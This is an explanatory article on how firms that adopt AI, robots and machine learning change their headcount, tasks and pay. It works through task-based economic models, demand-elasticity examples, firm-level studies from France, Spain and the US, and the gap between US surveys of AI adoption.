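# How firms reallocate labor when they adopt AI, and what it shows about the course of automation

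## What can happen to jobs inside a firm that adopts AI?

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. Artificial intelligence (AI) is its newest form, and since the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 the most visible kind has been generative AI, which produces text, code or images. A firm that adopts it can employ fewer people, or the same number with different skills. It can also keep the same workers and change their tasks or their pay. Economists now have payroll records, tax files, surveys, job advertisements and online résumés that help show which of these changes firms make and which workers they affect.

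Most of the theory now used to interpret that evidence comes from one family of models, to which Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Pascual Restrepo have contributed much. These models are based on the idea that technology usually takes over or speeds up particular tasks, and seldom a whole job at once.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

A job is a set of tasks that one person does for one wage. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (Imas and Shukla, 2026) uses the example of a project manager who thinks up ideas, collects feedback from the team, builds presentations and approves time sheets. AI can handle the time sheets and help with the presentations. The manager becomes more valuable to the firm if they use the time saved to come up with better ideas, but the firm would have no reason to keep a manager whose whole job was time sheets and presentations.

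AI's effect on a job depends partly on how its abilities are spread across the job's tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, contrast a system that files expense reports, which removes one chore, with a customer-service chatbot, which affects nearly everything a customer-service agent does. In their model, a firm wants less labor from an occupation when AI is more capable, on average, of doing that occupation's tasks. For any given average, though, the firm wants more of that labor when AI's abilities are concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can shift their time to the others.

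The value of that shift depends on how the tasks fit together. Imas and Shukla use a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so one bad step spoils the product. Economists call this an O-ring model, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imagine an employee who divides 40 hours evenly among four tasks, where the quality of each rises in proportion to the hours spent on it. If the firm automates one task, the other three get 13.3 hours each instead of ten. Their quality rises by a third, and the product of the three rises by a factor of about 2.4. Total output would then be no lower even if AI did its task at about 42 percent of the former quality. This result is generous because it assumes that extra time always improves the work at the same rate, and few reports get a third better because someone spent a third longer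 on them.

A firm that automates one of a job's twenty tasks still pays a full salary, and it saves that salary only when it automates the last remaining task. Firms therefore have the strongest reason to invest in automating jobs that consist of few tasks. This is why Imas and Shukla worry more about long-haul truck drivers than about management consultants, although AI can already help with far more of a consultant's work.

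### Displacement, productivity, new tasks and reallocation

Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, illustrate the model with a smartphone. The tasks include designing the phone, making the chip, assembling the parts, checking quality, managing inventory and selling the result. The firm assigns each task to whichever worker or machine can do it at the lowest cost, and a new technology changes those assignments.

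The first effect is displacement, in which software takes over a task and the firm needs fewer hours of human labor to produce the same output. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) specify that a firm switches to AI only if computing, plus the human time spent on review and correction, costs no more than having a person do the whole task. For example, if a task takes one hour of labor at $40 and the AI output needs 15 minutes of checking, the checking costs $10, so the firm switches only if computing costs $30 or less. Switching then saves 45 minutes of labor rather than the full hour.

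A second force, the productivity effect, raises the firm's demand for labor. Cheaper production lets the firm cut its price and sell more, and the extra output needs labor in every task that people still do. The effect is stronger when the firm saves more. At a computing cost of $29, the firm in the example displaces as much labor per task as it would at $1, but it saves $1 per task instead of $29, so its price will hardly fall. Automation can therefore displace a good deal of labor while doing little for productivity, as Acemoglu and colleagues warn.

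The third force is the creation of new tasks, such as computer-assisted design and software integration, which were not jobs until the technology existed. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) calls this the reinstatement effect, and in its model the effect always raises demand for labor. The effect has been large historically. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate by Autor and colleagues that roughly 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But the new work may appear in a different firm from the one that automated the old work. By 1998, firms that first hired anyone in 1978 or later, roughly the start of the personal-computer era, held 42 percent of US payroll jobs, while firms already operating in 1978 had shrunk on balance. A study that follows only established firms will therefore miss much of the job growth, even though it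 records the losses.

Finally, tasks move between groups of workers. People who lose work to a machine compete for neighboring tasks, which lowers the pay of the people already doing them and may push those people into other work. Acemoglu and colleagues call these ripple effects. The effects can also reach senior workers, because AI may help a junior worker do what only a senior colleague could do before.

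Acemoglu and colleagues measured two of these forces by comparing 500 groups of US workers, defined by traits such as education, age and gender, between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its pay fell 12 percent relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person fell 8.2 percent. When a group gained 10 percent more new tasks, its relative pay rose 8.5 percent and its hours rose 26 percent. These results suggest that both forces are big enough to matter, but they cover robots and older software over 36 years, so they are weak evidence of how fast generative AI will act.

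### How much more will customers buy?

Whether displacement outweighs the productivity effect inside a firm depends largely on how much more its customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, written e below, which is the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by one percent. Demand is elastic if e is above 1 and inelastic if it is below 1.

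Take a firm with 100 staff. AI cuts the labor needed per unit of output by 20 percent, which is the same as each worker producing 25 percent more per hour. That is a realistic size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the productivity gains in most workplace experiments between 15 and 30 percent. Suppose the price also falls by 20 percent, to 0.8 of its old level. The quantity sold then grows by a factor of 0.8^(−e), and each unit needs 0.8 times the old labor, so the firm employs

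100 × 0.8 × 0.8^(−e) = 100 × 0.8^(1−e) people.

The firm then employs about 89 people at e = 0.5 and exactly 100 at e = 1, because the extra sales at e = 1 use up all the labor saved. At e = 2, it grows to 125 people.

The calculation holds only if AI is free, wages don't change, labor is the firm's only expense, and the firm passes the whole saving on to its customers. Final headcount depends heavily on the last condition, as the following figures show.

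| Elasticity of demand | Price falls 20% (full saving passed on) | Price falls 10% (half passed on) | Price unchanged (firm keeps the saving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89 | 84 | 80 |
| 1 | 100 | 89 | 80 |
| 2 | 125 | 99 | 80 |

The middle column also applies to a firm that passes all of its cost savings on to customers through lower prices, but whose wages make up only half of its costs. Such a firm does not grow even when demand is quite elastic.

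The elasticity of demand also depends on whether a firm's rivals adopt AI. A firm that adopts alone and cuts its price can take customers from its rivals, so demand for its product is very elastic. When all its rivals do the same, each can grow only if customers buy more in total. Adopters can therefore expand while their industry sheds jobs. This is one form of what economists call the missing intercept problem, in which comparisons between firms cannot show an effect common to all of them.

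The formula is a special case of a model in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen 2019), which Bessen used to explain why employment in several manufacturing industries rose for decades under rapid automation and then fell. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles grew almost thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills hired more workers. Bessen roughly estimates that the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. In a VoxEU column, Bessen explains the change for cloth by noting that the average adult in the early 1800s owned one set of clothes and wanted more, while most closets were full by the mid-twentieth century.

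Bessen's argument may not carry over fully to AI, for two reasons. First, it covers only partial automation. If AI does an entire job, more demand won't bring the workers back, which is partly why Bessen, writing before ChatGPT, limited the forecast to ten or twenty years. Automation has rarely eliminated whole occupations in the past, though the record is old. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen attributes the disappearance of only one by 2010, elevator operator, largely to automation. Second, a firm saves labor as soon as the system works, but new customers arrive later. In Esposito and Zhang's simulations of a whole economy, a sudden gain in AI efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent at once. When the same gain arrives gradually over seven years, hours dip by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years.

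### Where a firm can make the change

Suppose demand is inelastic and the firm wants to go from 100 people to 89. It could dismiss 11 people. If 15 employees leave in a normal year, it could instead stop replacing them and reach 89 in about nine months. Separations (any end of a job, whether the worker quits or the firm dismisses them) affect current staff, while a hiring freeze affects people looking for work, many of them young. A count of layoffs alone would miss the reduction in staff at a firm that froze hiring.

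A firm can also keep its staff and change their tasks. Job titles and payroll totals then stay the same, and the change shows up only in the duties listed in new job advertisements, if at all.

"Augmentation" usually means that AI makes workers more productive or more useful at tasks they keep, but it can raise or lower their pay. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a technology that makes people better at some of their current tasks can lower their pay if demand for those tasks is inelastic, for the same reason that the firm in the example shrinks at e = 0.5. In *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the field, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues explain that pay also depends on expertise. It tends to rise when technology takes the simpler tasks and leaves the expert ones, and to fall when technology lets less qualified people do what only experts could do. In Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real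 Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025), David Autor compares an air traffic controller with a crossing guard. Automation has changed the controller's tools far more than the guard's, but a guard would still need years of training to do the controller's job, while a controller could do the guard's job tomorrow.

Finally, many firms buy labor from people who are not on their staff, such as freelance translators. A firm can cut this labor without dismissing any employees, and the cut won't appear in its payroll data. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand on online freelance platforms fell by 20 to 50 percent for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation.

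### Exposure and adoption

"AI's effect on jobs" can refer to two quite different measurements. AI exposure is a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. AI adoption is a particular firm's actual use of AI.

The best-known exposure score comes from a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues. It gives a task 1 point if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, half a point if that would take additional software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with four equally long tasks scoring 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 has an average exposure of about 63 percent. A person may still have to do much of the work in a task that AI speeds up, so this figure is not the share of the job that will disappear.

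Actual use of AI lags well behind these exposure scores. Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) matched the scores with records of how people use Claude, the company's AI model. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude's work-related use covered only 33 percent. Authorizing drug refills for pharmacies, for example, had the full score, but the two economists never saw Claude do it. Legal limits, special software and the need for human checks can hold use back. The 33 percent figure leaves out rival systems and gives half weight to use that assists a person instead of automating the task, so the true gap is probably smaller. Occupations also rank differently by current use than by exposure. Kolko (2026), in an analysis for Brookings, points out that several clerical jobs score high on exposure and low on current use.

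Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, count a firm as an adopter once it has advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build or run generative AI in the firm's work. By March 2025, 3.7 percent of the 281,000 US firms in their data had adopted by this definition. These were big firms, which accounted for 16 percent of employment. The definition excludes what Hosseini and Lichtinger call silent adoption, where employees use a chatbot without any company project. Silent adopters are therefore counted as non-adopters, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are and probably shrinks the measured effect.

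### Comparing firms that adopt with firms that do not

Most of the studies use a version of difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period.

Suppose that firms adopting AI average 400 employees before adoption and 420 three years later, a rise of 5 percent, while firms that do not adopt it go from 50 to 54, a rise of 8 percent. The comparison puts AI's effect on employment at 5 − 8 = −3 percentage points, because adopters grew by less than we would expect from the other firms' growth. If we looked only at adopters, AI would seem to have created jobs. The result also depends on the units. Counted in employees, adopters gained 20 and the others 4, so the estimated effect becomes positive. Percentages make more sense here because the firms differ so much in size.

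The estimate of minus three points measures the effect of AI only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without it, an assumption known as parallel trends. There is good reason to doubt this, because firms choose whether to adopt. Hampole and colleagues find that publicly traded US firms that use AI heavily are larger and more productive, pay higher wages and grow faster. Suppose the adopters in the example had outgrown the other firms by two points in every earlier three-year period. They would then have been expected to grow by 10 percent without AI, and the estimated loss would be five points instead of three. Researchers check the assumption by comparing the two groups in the years before adoption. This helps, but it cannot rule out a shock that hit adopters harder just as they took up AI. In 2022 and 2023, for example, interest rates rose sharply and a hiring boom in technology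 ended.

Many studies apply the same method to occupations instead of firms, comparing those with high and low exposure to AI. This avoids the problem that firms choose whether to adopt AI, but exposed occupations also differ from others in other ways. Kolko lists these differences: how much employers over-hired during the pandemic, how easily people can do the work from home, and how much the industry depends on immigrants or suffers from tariffs. Any of these could affect employment in the same years.

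### Three readings of the same change

People who agree on the numbers still disagree about what is happening, and most of their explanations fall into three types. The first is substitution, in which AI does tasks that workers did, so the firm needs less of their labor for the same output. The second is augmentation, in which AI makes workers better at the tasks they keep. The third is concentration of control, in which fewer people direct, check and decide on a larger share of the work. This can happen alongside either of the others. For example, if checking an AI-produced task takes a tenth of the time that doing it took, one experienced person can be responsible for what ten people used to produce.

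| | Substitution | Augmentation | Concentration of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Falls, unless lower prices bring in enough new demand | Holds or grows if demand is elastic; can fall if it is not | Can go either way |
| Junior hiring | Falls where AI does entry-level tasks | Holds or rises, as beginners become useful sooner | Falls relative to senior hiring |
| Pay | Falls or lags for people whose tasks AI takes | Rises for people whose remaining tasks need scarce skills | Rises for the few who direct the work, lags for the rest |
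| People directing the work | About as many as before | More, as ordinary staff direct AI in their own tasks | Fewer, each answering for more output |

The entries for headcount overlap, so headcount alone cannot distinguish substitution from augmentation. In the worked example, a 20 percent cut in labor per unit gives the same headcount (89, 100 or 125 people) whether AI took over a fifth of the work or made everyone a quarter faster.

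A drop in junior hiring looks more informative, though it also has several possible explanations. A law firm that used to hire 20 graduates a year might now hire ten because AI reviews the documents that graduates used to review, which is substitution. Or ten graduates with AI may do the work of 20 and clients don't need more, which is augmentation with inelastic demand. Or the partners may now check AI drafts themselves, so a layer of associates no longer assigns and approves work. The firm may also be cutting back because borrowing got expensive, or because it expects AI to be able to do the work in two years, though it can't yet. Hosseini and Lichtinger think such anticipation may explain why junior hiring fell so soon after ChatGPT appeared, but they say they can't test this with their data.

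Telling these apart requires a second fact about the same firm. If document review disappears from its advertisements for graduates, that points to substitution. A raise for the ten graduates it did hire would favor augmentation, although a pay cut would not rule it out. Testing for concentration of control requires counting the people who can approve work before it goes to a client, which a payroll file does not record.

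## Did firms that adopted robots and earlier AI shrink or grow?

Economists' studies of company records show that firms that adopted industrial robots or machine learning mostly grew. Robots spread through factories from the 1990s, and machine learning spread through offices in the 2010s. Machine learning is software that finds patterns in data to predict things such as fraud or next month's sales. The adopters' growth doesn't mean that either technology created jobs overall, because part of it came at the expense of firms that did not adopt.

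### Robots in France and Spain

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015, identifying robot buyers from a government survey, customs records, tax files and robot suppliers' client lists. Only 598 firms, about 1 percent, bought robots, but they accounted for 20 percent of manufacturing employment. Over the five years, total hours of work grew 10.9 percent more at adopters than at firms in the same industry and area that started with similar size and productivity. Value added, which is sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services, grew 20 percent more. The share of value added paid to workers fell by 4.3 percentage points at adopters.

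*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) uses a longer record, an annual survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that had adopted robots by 1998 increased their employment by more than 50 percent between 1998 and 2016, while firms that never used robots cut theirs by more than 20 percent. The comparison covers only about 25 adopters and 63 other firms, and it excludes every firm that closed.

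The adopters were also larger and more productive before they bought robots. Koch and colleagues therefore used the wider survey and gave more weight to non-adopters that had been similar to adopters beforehand. They estimated an employment gain of about 10 percent, with no losses even among low-skilled workers. They also report in VoxEU's *Robots and firms* that average pay at the adopting firms did not change.

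Researchers have found the same expansion in Canada, Denmark and the United States. But Acemoglu et al. (2025) point out that adopters were often already on a different growth path. A manufacturer that wins a large order may buy robots and hire staff in the same year, and matching it to firms that looked similar the year before will not separate the effect of the robots from the effect of the order.

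### Jobs taken from rivals

The same two studies also followed firms that did not buy robots. In Spain, non-adopters lost 10 percent of their jobs when robot users' share of industry sales rose from zero to one half, and they were more likely to close. In France, a 10-percentage-point rise in robot adoption among a firm's competitors went with a 2.5 percent fall in the firm's own employment. Acemoglu and colleagues combined the two effects for French manufacturing and found that growth at adopters raised industry employment by 0.7 percent while losses to competition lowered it by 3.9 percent, a net fall of 3.2 percent.

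Suppose an industry has 10,000 jobs, 2,000 of them at firms that buy robots. By the French estimates, the adopters gain 70 jobs and their rivals lose 390, assuming for simplicity that all the losses fall on non-adopters. Adopters then grow by 3.5 percent while the other firms shrink by 4.9 percent, a gap of 8.4 percentage points. Comparing the two groups would measure that gap correctly, but the same gap could occur with very different changes in the industry's total employment.

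| | Adopters (2,000 jobs) | Other firms (8,000 jobs) | Gap | Industry total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French estimates | +70 (+3.5%) | −390 (−4.9%) | 8.4 points | −320 |
| Rivals unaffected | +168 (+8.4%) | 0 | 8.4 points | +168 |
| Adopters don't grow, rivals shrink | 0 | −672 (−8.4%) | 8.4 points | −672 |

In its simplest form, a comparison between firms fits this equation:

growth of a firm = a + b × (1 if it adopted, 0 if it did not)

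The gap, b, is the same in every row of the table. The intercept, a, is the growth of the non-adopters, which is −4.9, 0 or −8.4 percent. In real data, a also includes the recession, the exchange rate and anything else that happened to the whole industry, so we can't tell how much of it the robots caused. The missing intercept problem gets its name from this, because without a we can't tell whether the industry gained 168 jobs or lost 672.

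Acemoglu and colleagues recovered part of it by comparing firms that share a main industry but have different sidelines, so some may face more competition from robot users. If those firms shrink more, the difference is a sign of business lost to adopters. The resulting total is still rough. It uses a gain of 3.5 percent at adopters, which is lower than the 10.9 percent above mainly because it weights firms by size, and which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The total also leaves out jobs that cheaper manufactured goods may have created in other industries.

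The balance can differ between countries too. *Robots and Work*, which covers US manufacturing plants from 2010 to 2022, reports 15 percent more employment at plants that adopted robots than at matched non-adopters. Non-adopters lost jobs there as well, but the gains and losses roughly canceled out within each industry.

### Machine learning before ChatGPT

Machine learning is harder to track than robots because it leaves no customs records, so researchers had to infer which firms were using it. Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo (2022) used US online job advertisements from 2010 to 2018. As Hampole and colleagues summarize the results, firms whose staff did work that AI could do posted fewer advertisements for non-AI jobs, but any effect on employment or pay across the exposed occupations and industries was too small to detect. Fewer advertisements need not mean fewer staff, because an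 advertisement records only an intention to hire and can lead to several hires.

Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson (2024) measured each firm's investment in AI by its workers with AI skills, whom they identified from online résumés. Firms that invested more grew faster, but the study found no measurable gain in productivity and no sign that the firms were automating jobs. This suggests that the firms used AI more to develop and sell products than to save labor. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, note that Babina and co-authors also found a positive effect on industry employment. This is some evidence against the French robot pattern, since an industry does not grow when its firms only take customers from one another. But industries that are growing for other reasons may also invest more in AI. Aghion and colleagues also cite a 2023 US study by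 Bonfiglioli and co-authors that found a negative effect on employment in local labor markets.

Aghion and colleagues used a French government survey that asks firms whether they use AI and for what. They compared 232 firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 with 636 that did not, and linked both groups to official employment records. Employment and sales each rose by about 5 percent more at adopters than at non-adopters. However, the groups were not very alike, since the average adopter had 108 employees before adoption and the average non-adopter had 35.

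Most surprisingly, Aghion and colleagues found that adopting firms increased employment in occupations that score high on AI exposure and whose tasks AI could plausibly take over. The increase appeared at firms that used AI in production or computer security, while firms that used it for administration slightly reduced such jobs. The effect on an occupation therefore depended on what the firm used AI for, which exposure scores don't measure. However, each group contains few firms, and the study period overlapped with the pandemic, when firms with good digital systems may have done better for reasons unrelated to AI.

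### From résumés to tasks

Hampole and colleagues went further by identifying which tasks each firm's AI was likely to affect. They started with 58 million online résumés and 14 million job advertisements from publicly traded US companies, mostly covering 2014 to 2023. Some of the résumés belong to employees who build or install AI systems and have good reason to describe their projects in detail. One at JP Morgan reported working on "risk and fraud forecasting models" for car loans, credit cards and mortgages. The economists used a language model to turn such descriptions into more than a million short statements of what a firm's AI does.

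They then compared each statement with about 20,000 task descriptions from O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. Another model converted every text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. The economists counted a task as exposed to an AI application if the pair's similarity was in the top 5 percent of all pairs. The JP Morgan example most closely matched a credit analyst's task of writing reports on lending risk.

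A task's exposure at a firm is the share of the firm's AI applications that match the task, multiplied by log(1 + N), a measure of how much AI the firm uses, where N is its total number of AI applications. If 6 of a bank's 40 applications match the task of assessing credit risk, the exposure is 0.15 × log(41), or 0.56. A bank with 400 applications and the same 15 percent share would score 0.90. Ten times as many applications raise the score by only 60 percent, which keeps a few very large technology firms from dominating the results.

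Hampole and colleagues tested whether AI replaced labor in exposed tasks using the skills listed in later job advertisements. They compared tasks within the same occupation, firm and year, after removing the economy-wide trend for each task. For each extra standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of exposure, the share of listed skills related to the task fell by about 2 percent over five years. If fraud modeling made up 10 percent of the skills in a bank's advertisements for analysts, that much extra exposure would reduce it to about 9.8 percent.

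That is a small change. An earlier version of the study put it at 4.5 percent, so the estimate also depends a good deal on method. Because it is a share, it shows that firms asked for relatively less of one skill, which could happen even if they hired more analysts. Still, it is direct evidence of task-level substitution. For claims adjusters, for example, mentions of document review and claims investigation skills fell steeply.

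### Average and concentrated exposure

Hampole and colleagues' model predicts that an occupation loses fewer jobs to AI when AI affects a few of its tasks strongly than when it affects all of them a little. To test this, they calculated the average exposure to AI of each occupation's tasks within each firm, giving more weight to important tasks. They also calculated how concentrated exposure was, measured by its variance across the tasks.

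Take two occupations with four equally important tasks each. In the first, every task has an exposure of 0.2. In the second, one task has an exposure of 0.8 and the others have none. Both average 0.2, but the variance is 0 in the first and 0.12 in the second, so the second should lose fewer jobs.

The data fit this prediction. Over five years, a one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's average exposure reduced its employment within the firm by about 14.5 percent relative to other occupations. A one-standard-deviation increase in the concentration of that exposure raised employment by about 7.5 percent. For instance, systems that automate customer service gave sales managers and telemarketers similar average exposure, but the managers' exposure was more concentrated, so the model predicts smaller losses for them.

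These estimates are meant to be causal, so they need differences in AI use that are unrelated to how well each firm would have done anyway. Hampole and colleagues used the universities where firms recruited in 2005 to 2009, before modern AI spread. For example, BNY Mellon and State Street are similar financial companies, but BNY Mellon hired mainly around Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey, while State Street hired mainly around Massachusetts. If more graduates from one set of universities later went into AI, the bank that already recruited there could adopt AI more cheaply. To measure which tasks AI affected, they used AI applications at other firms, since a firm may aim its own AI at jobs it has trouble filling.

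One objection is that firms with ties to Stanford or MIT may grow faster for reasons other than AI. When Hampole and colleagues dropped the 50 universities that produced the most AI workers, the 50 firms that employed the most of them, and the high-tech industries, the estimates shrank only slightly. This answers much of the objection, but a firm's recruitment patterns could still be related to its prospects in ways nobody has measured.

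### How growth offset the losses

The same method gives a large effect of AI on firm growth. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use raised a firm's revenue growth over five years by 9.7 percentage points and its employment growth by 6.8 points. Some of the added jobs were in exposed occupations.

The offset is easiest to see in the estimates for individual occupations. An occupation one standard deviation above the mean in average exposure, concentration and its firm's AI use would lose about 15 percent of its employment from the first, gain 7.5 percent from the second and gain almost 20 percent from the firm growth linked to the third. It would end up roughly 13 percent larger than an average occupation. Few occupations have that combination, and across the pay scale the three effects nearly cancel out. Within firms, employment in well-paid, highly exposed jobs fell by 3.1 percent relative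 to the least exposed jobs. Across all firms in the data, well-paid jobs gained slightly because more of them were at companies that adopted AI and grew.

Food preparation and serving jobs had almost no exposure to AI, yet their employment fell by 4.6 percent relative to the average because restaurants and similar employers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly. Employment in business and financial jobs, which were highly exposed, fell by only 2.2 percent.

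Hampole and colleagues describe the overall employment effect as modest, but they can only be referring to shifts between occupations. Their method removes changes common to all firms in a given year, and the gains and losses it assigns to occupations add up to zero by construction. As they acknowledge, it cannot show whether AI raised or lowered the total number of jobs. If adopters grew by taking customers from firms that were slower to adopt, as in French manufacturing, the growth that preserved jobs in exposed occupations at one company may have eliminated jobs at another.

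### What tax records add

Online résumés cover office workers well and other workers badly, and they do not record pay. *Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) linked a mandatory US Census Bureau survey of firms to the tax forms that record each employee's wages. Among firms that used AI, 83 percent reported that AI had not changed the size of their workforce, 11 percent that AI had increased it and 6 percent that AI had reduced it. When firms are weighted by employment, 19 percent reported an increase and 3 percent a reduction. Yet 37 percent of the adopters had said they wanted AI to automate workers' tasks. Many firms evidently automated some tasks, or tried to, without reducing their workforce.

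The tax records give independent evidence of what happened to those people. Chequer and colleagues compared coworkers at firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022. Around the time of adoption, wages grew 2 to 3 percent more for workers in the most exposed tenth of occupations than for others at the same firm, and the exposed workers were no more likely to suffer the sharp fall in earnings that usually follows a layoff. This average hides losses at firms that were shedding labor, where exposed workers did worse by roughly 6 to 7 percent. Comparing coworkers also can't detect a change that raised or lowered everyone's pay at a firm.

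### What differs for generative AI

The AI adopters in Aghion and colleagues' study had all adopted it by 2020, and Hampole and colleagues' data end in 2023. Chequer and colleagues warn that their survey may miss much of the effect of modern language models. The same mechanisms should apply to these models, but there are reasons to expect a different balance between them.

Generative AI does different tasks from earlier AI. In Hampole and colleagues' results, employment in legal occupations rose 7.6 percent relative to the average, because earlier AI could do little legal work and law jobs were often at growing firms. A language model can summarize a contract or draft a letter, so legal occupations are now much more exposed. A chatbot can also help with many of a job's tasks at once, and in Hampole and colleagues' model such broad exposure is the kind that reduces employment.

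The way firms obtain AI has also changed. About half of the intensive AI users in Chequer and colleagues' survey did their own AI research and development, and exposed workers gained more in occupations where such work was common. *Adoption of AI by Firms* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2025) reports that the share of German AI users who bought their systems rose from 60 percent in 2019 to 70 percent in 2023, while the share who developed their own stayed around 15 percent. If a firm's rivals can buy the same tool at the same time, the firm has less chance to grow at their expense, and in the earlier studies that growth protected exposed jobs. Buying was not new, though, since most of the French adopters before 2020 already used ready-made software.

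The effect of newer AI on employment depends heavily on whether it still complements workers. Chequer and colleagues used the wage gains of exposed workers to estimate how strongly labor and AI complement each other, then simulated an economy in which the share of workers' skills that AI can automate rises ninefold. Long-run unemployment rose from 4.5 to 6.3 percent. When they ran the same simulation with AI as a perfect substitute for labor, unemployment reached 14.8 percent. The wage data behind the 6.3 percent figure come from firms that adopted AI in 2021 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT.

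## How many firms use AI, and what do they say it has done to their staff?

Many more firms have adopted AI since ChatGPT appeared, but estimates of how many differ widely. At the end of 2025, the US Census Bureau put the share of US firms using AI at 18 percent, while a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives put it at 78 percent. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the surveys ask, whom they ask and how they count.

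### Why the adoption rates differ

The Census figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 US businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker whose marketing team wrote all its advertisements with ChatGPT could truthfully answer no. The Bureau then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate jumped from about 10 percent to 17 percent. In the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), Alexander Bick and four co-authors attribute the jump to the new wording.

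Even the new Census question may miss much of firms' AI use. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, shows firms a list of eight AI technologies and asks whether they use any of them. In its data, firms that use AI for any purpose are on average five times as common as firms that use it in production. The St. Louis Fed economists applied this relationship to the United States, where about 7 percent of firms used AI in production in early 2025, and predicted that 34 percent used it for some purpose. The new Census question found half that. A list probably helps people remember more uses, since a manager who thinks of AI as ChatGPT may still tick "speech recognition". But the European relationship may also not hold for American firms. For October 2025, when 10 percent of firms used AI in production, it predicts 45 percent, which is even further from the measured rate.

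*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives between November 2025 and January 2026. It also counted a firm as a user if it had any item on a list, which includes machine learning, text generation, robotics and autonomous vehicles. On average 69 percent of firms did. The rate was 78 percent in the United States, 71 percent in the United Kingdom, 65 percent in Germany and 59 percent in Australia. Only 41 percent of firms used language models to generate text, so the 69 percent includes many that use only other kinds of AI. A revised version of the study has since raised the overall figure to 78 percent, according to Orrell (2026) in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*.

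The American figure of 78 percent is the share of the labor force that works at firms that use AI, not the share of firms that use it (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). If nine firms have ten employees each, a tenth has 210, and only the tenth uses AI, adoption is 10 percent by number of firms and 70 percent weighted by employment. The real distribution is even more lopsided. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of US firms but employ 56 percent of the workers, and they are the most likely to use AI.

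The Census Bureau's own data suggest that these differences in sampling and counting are not the main reason the surveys disagree, although Allen thinks they are. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 117,000 businesses' answers to a special set of AI questions that the Bureau added from November 2025. Adoption was 18 percent of firms, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. Weighting therefore accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18 and 78, and most of the rest must come from the questions and the people who answered them.

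Executives may know of AI projects that the person filling in a Census form has never heard of. About a tenth of Census respondents say they don't know whether their business uses AI. Allen notes that executives may also feel some pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Both surveys also depend on who agrees to take part. The Atlanta Fed's panel consists of volunteers, and only about 10 percent of businesses responded to the Census supplement. Selection can be even stronger in commercial data. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey reported regular AI use at their organizations, but Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, points out that 36 percent of them worked at organizations with revenue above $1 billion.

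Staff also use AI without any decision by the firm. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, while only 18 percent of firms used it in a business function. So in at least 5 percent of firms, staff used AI although the firm reported no use in a business function. The table lists the US rates, all from late 2025 or January 2026.

| What counts as use | Unit | Rate | Source |
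|---|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services (old Census question) | Firms | 10% | St. Louis Fed |
| AI in any business function (new Census question) | Firms | 18% | Bonney and colleagues |
| The same | Firms, weighted by employment | 32% | Bonney and colleagues |
| Staff use AI in work tasks | Firms | 23% | Bonney and colleagues |
| The same | Firms, weighted by employment | 41% | Bonney and colleagues |
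| The worker uses generative AI at work | Workers | 41% | Allen |
| The firm uses language models, according to an executive | Firms, weighted by employment | 54% | Allen |
| The firm uses any listed kind of AI, according to an executive | Firms, weighted by employment | 78% | Allen |

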